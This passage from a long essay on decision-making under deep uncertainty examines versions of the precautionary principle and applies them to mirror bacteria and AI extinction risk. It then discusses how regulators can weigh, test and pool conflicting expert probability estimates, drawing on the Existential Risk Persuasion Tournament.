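With the agency's original figures, the threshold is 10/1,010, or 1 in 101. If the larger harvests hardly mattered and G were 0.1, it would be about 1 in 10,000. So when the gains are small and the loss is unacceptable, the threshold is close to zero. A realistic loss has a probability above zero, and without reliable probabilities nobody can show that it is below the threshold. Someone who maximises expected utility would therefore usually agree with Gardiner. This makes his version of the principle easier to accept, but also less of an alternative to expected utility than it first appears. It is mainly useful when people cannot do the calculation.

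The fourth condition, that the threat must be a realistic possibility, has wide support. Jeroen Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate decisions, observes that scholars accept this condition even when they disagree about almost everything else. However, they have not agreed on what counts as realistic.

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, challenges his claim that his version of the principle matches our intuitions about central cases. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match those intuitions better, and concludes that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. The navigation example gives this conclusion some support, since a captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and keeps well away from the rocks without comparing the worst outcomes of a list of options. But an agency that must approve or reject a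 release needs some rule for that choice, even if precaution also involves much else.

### Sunstein's and Steel's versions

Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle, but in his book *Laws of Fear* he proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" to replace it when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. He argues that regulators should then allow a large margin of safety and choose the least costly way of achieving it. For ordinary risks, he thinks they should weigh costs against benefits.

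Sunstein's version has no counterpart to Gardiner's second condition. His regulator may take precautions even when the technology's benefits matter a great deal, but she has to limit the burden of those precautions. If hungry people needed the worm, she might allow a sterile strain on one island, whereas Gardiner's version would not apply.

The philosopher Daniel Steel leaves all three variables open. He begins with a general requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The decision maker then chooses a kind of threat, a level of evidence and a response, and tests the result for proportionality. The test has two parts:

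- Consistency: the version that justifies a precaution must not also condemn that precaution.
- Efficiency: if several precautions pass the first part, she should prefer the less costly ones.

One version of the precautionary principle is "if there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, stop it". Under this rule, we should cut greenhouse gas emissions, because they could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But the rule also forbids ending all use of fossil fuels next week, because food would stop reaching cities, which could plausibly cause a catastrophe too. It permits a carbon tax that rises over several decades, because nobody has described a similar route from the tax to disaster. If a tax and a set of detailed regulations would cut emissions equally, whichever costs less is preferable on efficiency grounds.

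### When inaction is dangerous too

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle is that it "threatens to be paralyzing". If releasing the worm might ruin the soil and keeping it in the laboratory might prolong a famine, a rule against every activity with possible serious effects forbids both. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to provide guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, someone who worries about new crops may never think of the people who will go hungry without them.

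The philosopher Neil Manson argued that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough reason to forbid an action, we must also forbid every precaution, since any precaution might eventually lead to a catastrophe.

This objection is sound against a strong version that applies to bare possibilities, but it can be answered for the other versions. The Rio version forbids no activity, so it cannot paralyse anyone. Gardiner's fourth condition excludes Manson's far-fetched catastrophes. A version fails Steel's consistency test if it condemns the precaution it recommends.

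The precautionary principle is harder to apply when both options have a realistic route to disaster. Suppose an agency must decide whether to release a worm that could help prevent a famine but might damage the soil. Harvests are already failing, while the evidence of soil damage comes from one laboratory study. If a plausible mechanism is enough evidence, the principle forbids both releasing the worm and withholding it. Steel's method allows the agency to raise the standard to harm that has been seen in the field. Only the famine then qualifies, so the agency should release the worm. But an official who already wanted to release it could have raised the standard to get that result. To guard against this, the agency could fix its standard of evidence before it knows which option the standard will favour. The European Commission's communication on the precautionary principle includes a similar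 safeguard, that measures should be consistent with those already taken in similar cases.

### Peterson's theorems

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle contradicts other plausible requirements of rational choice. Stewart (2025) explains and strengthens Peterson's two theorems in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

The first concerns a principle with two parts. If one option is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, we should prefer the other, and if the two are equally likely to do so, we should be indifferent. Suppose that the agency has to release one of two strains of worm:

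| | Much larger harvests | Slightly larger harvests | Ruined soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain A | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Strain B | 39% | 60% | 1% |

The strains are equally likely to ruin the soil, so under the principle the agency should be indifferent between them. But strain A is obviously better, because it has a higher chance of the best result and the same chance of the worst. The principle therefore conflicts with the requirement that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible. A defender can drop the principle's second part and choose between the strains by their harvests. Stewart accepts that some defenders would do this, and it seems enough to answer the first theorem.

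The second theorem is more serious because it uses a much weaker principle. Under this principle, we should reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, provided that the two catastrophes are equally bad and neither probability is negligible. Peterson combined this with the idea that people may, to some extent, trade the probability of catastrophe against other things. Suppose strain C has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the soil and will probably improve harvests slightly, while strain D has a 2 per cent chance of ruining the soil and will probably end hunger. If the difference of 1 percentage point is large enough for the principle to apply, the agency must reject D, and anyone who thinks D is acceptable has to give up the principle.

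Steel replied that any figure for the extra chance of disaster that would exactly offset a better harvest is arbitrary. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson wrongly assumed that fatal and non-fatal outcomes can be compared in value. He also thought the precautionary principle mainly concerns cases where people cannot compare all the probabilities either.

Stewart shows that the contradiction arises even without assuming an exact offset, a complete ranking of outcomes or a complete ranking of probabilities. It requires only one pair of options where one is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe but is still an acceptable choice.

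In this form the theorem is almost obvious, since "never accept such an option" contradicts "such an option is acceptable at least once". Stewart's criticism therefore depends on whether such an option is ever acceptable. For a principle meant to cover every decision, it surely is, so the criticism succeeds. It has less force against Gardiner's version, which applies only when people care little about the possible gains. A trade is worth making only if there is a gain worth having, so cases like strain D fall outside this version. But it also covers fewer decisions, as Stewart predicts for anyone who refuses such trades.

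He also suggests using both kinds of reasoning in sequence. The agency first applies Levi's first test, which retains any option that is best for some admissible probability, and then applies a cautious rule to the remaining options. If biologists put the probability of ruin between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20, both releasing and withholding the worm pass the first test, and the agency should withhold it under the cautious rule. If they put the probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200, releasing the worm is better throughout the range, so the agency should release it even though ruin is still possible.

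### Where to set the threshold

A precautionary rule needs a threshold at which the evidence is strong enough to act on. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that this requirement defeats the principle when uncertainty is deep. His example is whether AI systems could be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Some writers recommend low-cost precautions for any system with a significant probability of sentience. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who defends this approach, gives no figure and asks instead whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland objects that estimates of this probability have such wide margins of error that we often can't tell which side of the threshold a system is on.

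A ban on creating any AI system that might be conscious would avoid the need for an estimate, but McClelland thinks the same difficulty would arise in deciding which systems the ban covers. People would disagree about this because only some experts are certain that today's language models are not conscious.

Gardiner and Steel can reply that they do not need a numerical threshold, because they ask whether an outcome is realistic or whether there is a scientifically plausible way for it to happen. These questions are easier to argue about than a number, since a biologist can point to a gap in the proposed mechanism. But "plausible" also has borderline cases, so the reply only reduces the difficulty.

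The precautionary principle works better as a decision rule when the response is matched to the evidence. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and experts put its probability between 1 and 5 per cent, the expected loss is between 10 and 50. A precaution that removes the danger is then worth taking on every expert's estimate if it costs less than 10, and on none if it costs more than 50. The experts need to settle the probability only for precautions that cost between 10 and 50.

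McClelland's own solution is to ask an easier question. Nobody knows how to test whether a machine is conscious, but researchers may be able to find out whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. A machine without such states cannot suffer, even if it is conscious. The same approach can help when nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, because scientists may still be able to test one of the steps that would lead to it.

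### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because it works in small steps and could not reverse so many molecules at once. Scientists, however, might be able to build one.

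In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, describe how a catastrophe could happen:

1. The bacteria find food. Many ordinary bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that are the same in both forms, and such nutrients exist in the wild and inside animals. Engineers could also enable mirror bacteria to eat ordinary glucose.
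2. They enter bodies through the small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs that bacteria cross all the time.
3. Immune systems fail to clear them, because immune recognition depends on the shape of molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the pieces that the immune system needs for recognition, and do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.
4. They persist outside bodies too. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. They would spread, evolve and keep infecting new hosts.

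The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. It gave no probability.

Adamala and colleagues considered and rejected a safeguard like the weakened bacteria of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on a substance that does not occur in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to lose this dependence, and someone could fairly easily remove it on purpose. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would protect only some people and some fields, because nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem.

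They therefore recommended that no one create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted governments to prohibit research with this goal, funders not to pay for it, and no one to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They did not want new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

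Few scientists seem to have argued publicly for building mirror bacteria, but some doubt parts of the warning. According to a Russian-language kz24.news article, *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers noted that the reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues answered that a bacterium the immune system does not attack might not need any special means of infection, because it could simply multiply in the tissues. Nobody has tested either claim on a whole mirror bacterium.

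At a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published in 2026, individual speakers noted that the risk from mirror life is highly uncertain and that experts' assessments of it differ widely. One thought that natural barriers might limit progress towards a mirror organism that could reproduce, and another thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. Such barriers would be a reason to expect a delay, but not a reason to think the organism would be safe if someone made it. The view that it is too early is a stronger argument against detailed controls on the sale of mirror chemicals, which would burden useful research, than against simply refusing to fund the creation of mirror life.

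After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In March 2026, according to ECOticias, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum on mirror life. The forum is meant to define clear "red lines" before mirror life becomes feasible, according to United Nations University.

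The United States has gone beyond statements and advice by banning federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, a category that covers experiments likely to make pathogens more dangerous. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) dates the policy to 28 July 2026. A footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) reads "This includes creation of mirror organisms", and *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) also lists such work among the prohibited kinds of research. A ban on federal funding would not by itself stop a laboratory that had enough money from other sources.

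Gardiner's first condition, that decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, clearly holds for mirror bacteria. No mirror bacterium has ever existed, so there are no records from which to estimate probabilities, and the feared chain of events has several untested steps.

The second condition probably holds too. Without mirror bacteria, people would lose only the benefits that nothing else can provide. Adamala and colleagues found few such benefits, since chemists can make mirror molecules by other means. Their judgement is more credible because several of them were giving up their own ambitions. The condition would be in doubt if someone found a disease that only a living mirror cell could cure.

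The outcomes are unacceptable by any ordinary standard, but the third condition assumes that the cautious option guarantees something better, and one country's caution may not. If one country refuses to build mirror bacteria and another builds them, the first may suffer the same catastrophe. The worst outcome is then the same for both of its options, so maximin gives it no reason to refrain. It should still refrain, because building its own would not protect it from anyone else's and would add a second source of danger. But only joint restraint can provide the guarantee. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, plans for joint restraint. According to the summary that Homeland Security News Wire published, the report recommends that the United States start with other scientific powers, above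 all China, and warns against waiting to see what happens, since the first successful experiment might already be too late to contain.

The fourth condition, Gardiner's requirement that the disaster be realistic, is the most open to dispute. Experiments support some of the steps, and biologists can say what evidence would count against the others, so the danger is more than a mere possibility. Whether the steps would combine into a worldwide disaster is much less certain, but the condition requires only a realistic danger, and the evidence seems good enough for that.

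An expected-utility calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that mirror bacteria would save 10,000 lives that nothing else could save, but might cause a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. Building the bacteria would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were below about 1 in 100,000, and nobody can credibly claim that it is.

The recommendation also passes Steel's test. It is consistent, because nobody has described a plausible way for a ban on mirror bacteria to cause a catastrophe. It also gives up fewer benefits than a ban on all mirror biology would, because it allows research on mirror molecules. That research may show whether the fear is justified, since scientists can study how immune systems respond to mirror proteins without building a mirror bacterium. With polywater, the only way to test the danger was to make the substance. But a whole mirror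 organism could behave differently from its parts, so scientists may never be able to prove safety this way, and the ban could become permanent by default.

Scientists may have agreed so quickly because restraint required little sacrifice. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article, lists five conditions that made the halt possible. The field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money was at stake, the community was small, no country had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

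### A legal duty of precaution about AI

Few of those conditions hold for AI, and Druzin and colleagues turn to law because they think that competing companies and countries cannot restrain themselves. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many experts warn of this risk, although scientists disagree about whether it is real.
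2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. It began with the environment, but treaties have extended it to public health and biotechnology, so it can cover AI.
3. It requires states to act and does not merely permit them to. In 2011, for example, an international tribunal on the law of the sea linked precaution to states' duty of care, which applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
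4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones, and human rights courts have the power to hear complaints.

The second and third steps are the weakest, as the article's footnotes partly show. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. Some lawyers still apply it only to the environment. Even if a court accepted the duty, it might require states only to investigate the risk and share information.

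Critics of AI regulation argue on cost-benefit grounds that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger of extinction is speculative. One of them, John McGinnis, cites Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* in support. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for this kind of case. When a risk may be catastrophic and no one can assign it a probability, he thinks that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". His anti-catastrophe principle would therefore justify regulating AI before anyone has proved the threat.

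They are right about Sunstein, and their reply answers critics who use his book to reject all precaution. But he supports less precaution than they want. They also propose that governments keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the possible harms, and that developers bear the burden of proof. They admit that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read such a reversal into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. Their proposal is close to the World Charter's standard, the kind of precaution Sunstein called paralysing. Under his own principle, regulators would look for the least costly way to obtain the margin of safety.

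Sunstein's exception also applies only when there are no usable probabilities, yet the article cites surveyed researchers who put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If regulators trusted such figures, the exception would no longer apply, but they would not need it, because expected value would justify very costly precautions against a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If they distrust the figures, as they have some reason to, his principle applies.

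Gardiner's version supports the paper's argument less well. The paper says that the benefits of AI are too great for people to give up developing it, so by its own account Gardiner's second condition is not met.

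## Not knowing which experts to rely on

A regulator who reads that AI researchers put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more has to decide whether to believe them, usually without being able to check the figure herself. Hansson's advice in *Decision making under great uncertainty* depends on whether the acknowledged experts disagree with one another or people disagree about who the experts are.

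### When recognised experts disagree

In the first situation, Hansson advises following the majority unless a minority holds the more cautious view. He also suggests asking the experts how sure they are and taking their answers into account.

Suppose ten biologists advise the agency on the earthworm. Nine put the probability that it will ruin the soil at 0.1 per cent, and the tenth puts it at 10 per cent. With the agency's original utilities, releasing the worm is worthwhile only if the probability is below 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. Release is therefore worthwhile on the majority's estimate, but under Hansson's exception the agency should keep the worm in the laboratory. The argument for the exception is that the agency could lose 1,000 units of utility by wrongly ignoring the tenth biologist, but would lose only 10 by wrongly following her advice.

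As a general rule, though, the exception lets any lone alarmist veto a technology, so an agency that consults more experts would reject more harmless technologies. If each expert independently has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18 per cent for a panel of ten and 87 per cent for a panel of a hundred. The letter that warned against making polywater was a lone warning of this kind. It is also unclear how to apply the exception if another dissenter warns that people will starve without the worm.

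It seems better to give the tenth biologist some weight without giving her a veto. If w is the probability that she is right and the other nine are wrong, then

probability of ruin = (1 − w)×0.001 + w×0.1

This is above 1 in 101 when w is above about 9 per cent. So the agency should keep the worm if it gives her a 1 in 10 chance of being right, even though it thinks she is probably wrong, and release the worm if it gives her a 1 in 100 chance. The agency should give her more weight if she can describe how the damage would happen and the other nine have tried and failed to find a mistake in her account. If they have not examined it, the agency should first ask them to.

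Asking experts how sure they are works best when they answer in numbers. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked colleagues what they had meant by calling a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". They had all approved the wording, but the odds they gave ranged from 1 to 4 (a 20 per cent probability) up to 4 to 1 (80 per cent).

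The same article describes a survey from October 2005, when health officials feared a bird flu pandemic. Most of the public health experts thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that the virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years, and a minority put the chance higher. Technology experts asked the same question gave higher figures than most of the health experts. They may have seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the health experts expected the disease to kill 15 per cent of those who caught it, so a 10 per cent chance was enough to worry them.

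An expert's confidence is useful to others only if it matches how often she is right. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. American rain forecasts are well calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from foreign policy experts for many years and found that the experts were generally overconfident. An agency that gave more weight to the most confident experts could therefore be relying on the least accurate.

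### When people disagree about who is an expert

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) distinguishes two meanings of "expert". The word can mean someone whose judgement gets extra weight because of her qualifications and experience, or someone whose forecasts are especially accurate. Often a person is an expert in only one of these senses. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reviewed nine studies that compared experts' judgements of risk with those of ordinary people, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. Experience alone is not enough to make someone's judgements accurate. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they judged the frequency of different hands no better than other people did.

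Weather forecasters do well because they have plenty of data, make forecasts constantly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts catastrophes gets almost no such feedback. If people heed her warning about a project and stop it, she will never find out whether she was right. Wright and colleagues conclude that, for events in the far future, an analyst can check only whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, for example whether they add up to 100 per cent.

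Some people's opinions are still better than others'. An expert may have information that others lack, understand the causes involved or be unusually good at forecasting in general. Rae and Alexander point out that all three advantages are weakest when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well. They think expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only where experts understand the local causes well. The agency should therefore trust a soil biologist more about whether the worm can carry a certain fungus than about what would happen to farming across a continent.

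This supports Hansson's first piece of advice for the second situation, to divide the question until people can agree on who is an expert on each part. For mirror bacteria, immunologists could judge whether an immune system would clear them, and ecologists whether they would find food in the wild. But someone still has to combine the answers, and people may disagree about who is qualified to do that.

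Hansson also suggests having specialists review one another's work, helping experts explain themselves more clearly to decision-makers, and testing the experts' opinions in trial studies. Peer review can reveal mistakes, but it will not persuade farmers who distrust all biologists. A trial is fairer, because the farmers and the biologists could each predict what the worm will do to drainage and harvests on a sealed plot, and the agency could see who was closer. Unfortunately, trials are most needed for technologies that could cause a catastrophe, and for some of these the trial itself could cause it.

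### What a layperson can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who cannot judge a subject for herself could reasonably choose between two experts on it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the two experts give;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
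- their track records.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a layperson has about which experts to trust. A layperson in 2000 could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps making such predictions correctly, people who know no astronomy have good reason to trust her next one. Nobody has such a record for a catastrophe that has never happened. Someone who has said every year that a technology is safe has been right so far, but she probably would have been even if the yearly risk were 1 per cent.

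The number of experts on each side is useful evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose that the agency gives a danger a probability of 10 per cent, and that a certain biologist would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. A second biologist who is just as reliable and did her own experiments would raise it to 64 per cent. But if the second biologist simply repeats whatever the first one says, her warning adds nothing and the probability stays at 31 per cent. In general, the second warning multiplies the odds by

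P(second warns | first warns, danger real) / P(second warns | first warns, danger not real)

This ratio is 1 for someone who follows the first biologist equally often whether she is right or wrong. Experts on an unprecedented catastrophe often rely on the same few papers and models, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than two or three would. Qualifications are also weaker evidence than usual, because they show that someone has mastered the existing knowledge in her field.

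Experts' interests are fairly easy to check. Goldman cites an analysis of studies on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies fund studies of their most promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify some suspicion. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. The physicists who reviewed the colliders belonged to a profession that wanted to use them, and people who spend their careers working on a danger usually thought it was serious before they began.

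A layperson who cannot tell whether a claim about soil chemistry is true can still compare the experts' arguments and notice that one has an answer to every objection while the other ignores several. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a practised debater can create the same impression. For unprecedented catastrophes, such evidence may be the best she has. She can make it more reliable by having the experts reply to each other in writing, which reduces the advantage of being a quick speaker, and by asking a third specialist whether the replies answer the objections.

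### Combining the estimates

If the agency cannot choose between two experts, it can combine their estimates, which statisticians call pooling. Suppose that one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The simplest method, linear pooling, is to take the average:

(0.1% + 10%)/2 = 5.05%

Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. A probability of 0.1 per cent is odds of about 0.001 and a probability of 10 per cent is odds of about 0.111, so the result is

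√(0.001001 × 0.1111) ≈ 0.01055,

which is a probability of about 1.04 per cent. The second figure is much lower because the geometric mean depends on ratios. It treats the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent as about as large as the step from 1 to 10.

The linear average is right if the agency thinks one of the two experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one. The high estimate then mostly determines the average, as it did in the case where physicists' safety arguments might contain a flaw. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates, which is a serious fault when experts may be overconfident that something is safe. If the first expert lowers her figure from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, the linear average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.1 per cent. If she says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the second expert says.

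One advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same answer whether the agency combines the experts' estimates before or after revising them on new evidence. Suppose that both experts learn of a test result that is nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If they revise their estimates separately and the agency then takes the linear average, it gets 25 per cent. If the agency averages first and revises afterwards, it gets 32 per cent. With the geometric mean, it gets about 9 per cent in either order. The linear average can also be made consistent if the agency changes the experts' weights in light of the result. The second expert thought the danger more likely, so the result should have surprised her less, which gives the agency some reason to trust her more. If it adjusts the weights accordingly, it gets 32 per cent in either order.

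Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, argues that many of the theoretical reasons for preferring one pooling method are irrelevant to realistic policy decisions, and cautiously recommends linear pooling. The choice of method can change the decision. For the panel of ten biologists, the agency should keep the worm if it uses the linear average, which is 1.09 per cent, but release it if it uses the geometric mean, which is about 0.16 per cent.

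### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The averages above give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's "Classical Method" gives more weight to better judges. The organisers ask each expert for a best estimate and a range for the quantity they want to know, and also ask test questions whose answers only the organisers know. Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions with ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the answer. The first expert's ranges contain 18 of the answers and the second's contain only 8, so the second is badly overconfident. If the organisers give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and they estimate the probability of the catastrophe at 0.1 and 10 per cent respectively, the pooled estimate is 1.09 per cent. With the weights reversed, it would be 9.01 per cent.

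Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that the test mainly measures skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little but is aware of it may outscore a specialist who is slightly overconfident. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward good calibration, and that there is no reason to expect people who are well calibrated on the test questions to be poorly calibrated on the real one. Rae and Alexander note that the dispute has lasted 25 years, which shows how hard it is to get convincing evidence about experts' estimates of risk.

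Cooke's reply is more convincing when the test questions closely resemble the real one, and for an unprecedented catastrophe they can't. A good estimate of how fast *E. coli* grows on a particular nutrient, for example, would not show that an expert can judge whether mirror bacteria would spread worldwide. Estimates of small probabilities are also hard to test. If an expert gives a probability of 0.1 per cent to each of a hundred unrelated events and none happens, her estimates look excellent. But even if the true probability of each event were 1 per cent, ten times her figure, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none happened.

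### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Experts might also settle a disagreement by discussing it. In the Delphi method, which Roussos describes, a panel answers a questionnaire and then sees a summary of everyone's answers. Those whose answers fall outside the middle half of the range must explain them, and everyone may revise their answers. The panel repeats this two or three times. But members may move towards the view of the panel's most prominent member instead of the best argument.

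From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test of discussion on this subject, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had a record of very accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They estimated the probability of various disasters, explained their reasons and argued in teams, with prizes for persuading others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups agreed on.

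They did not agree. The table gives the medians, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | About 3% |

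Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, as people may do when they won't soon be embarrassed by the result. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

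The format may also be partly to blame. Some participants later wrote that the work was tiring, replies were slow, and they never got to know their anonymous teammates. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The specialists may also not have represented their fields well. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The exact figures also deserve caution because the format of the answers can affect estimates. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. Specialists and superforecasters are more used to such numbers, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody had measured it.

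In April and May 2023 the organisers tried again with people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were very concerned about AI to find questions whose answers would change their minds. By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 0.1 per cent, and the concerned group's was about 20 per cent. But their median probabilities of serious harm to humanity from AI, including large falls in population, over the next thousand years were about 30 and 40 per cent. The two groups therefore disagreed more about how soon powerful AI might do great harm than about whether it could.

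### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Comparing the two groups' short-term forecasts with what happened might help in deciding which group to rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

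The specialists were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated laypeople, but the typical participant did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is some evidence for pooling forecasts.

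People's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, which is the most important result for choosing between experts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on forecasts of long-term risk comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

The results on AI are still a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve, and anyone who relied on slow progress to justify a low estimate of the danger should raise that estimate. But someone could expect fast progress and still think that people will keep the systems under control. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a probability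 of 1 per cent, and the specialists 9 per cent.

### How experts' own values enter their answers

Two experts can also appear to disagree about the facts when they differ only about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that the agency asks two biologists whether the worm is safe, and that both put the probability of ruin at 2 per cent. Each will call the worm unsafe if that probability is above a threshold, which depends on the harm each mistake would do, as in the calculation for Gardiner's principle. Both biologists put the harm from missing a real danger at 1,000. The first thinks losing the larger harvests would be a minor matter and puts the harm from a false alarm at 10. Her threshold is 1 in 101, the same as the agency's, so she says the worm is unsafe. The second has worked in hungry villages and puts the harm from a false alarm at 100. His threshold is 100/1,100, or 1 in 11, so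 he says it is safe. An agency that heard only their answers might order more soil tests, even though the biologists already agree on the probability of ruin.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such value judgements, because they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probability and let the decision-maker choose. Jeffrey's advice works in this example, since both biologists would report 2 per cent and the agency could use its own values.

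Experts' concerns can affect their probability estimates through choices they make earlier in the research. Before calculating a probability, a biologist may have to decide whether a patch of dead grass counts as damage, whether to repeat an odd result and which of two models to use. Someone who most fears missing a danger may make these choices differently from someone who most fears a false alarm, and the final percentage will reflect all of them. Experts can't list every such choice, but they can report the main ones and say how the result would change if they had decided otherwise.

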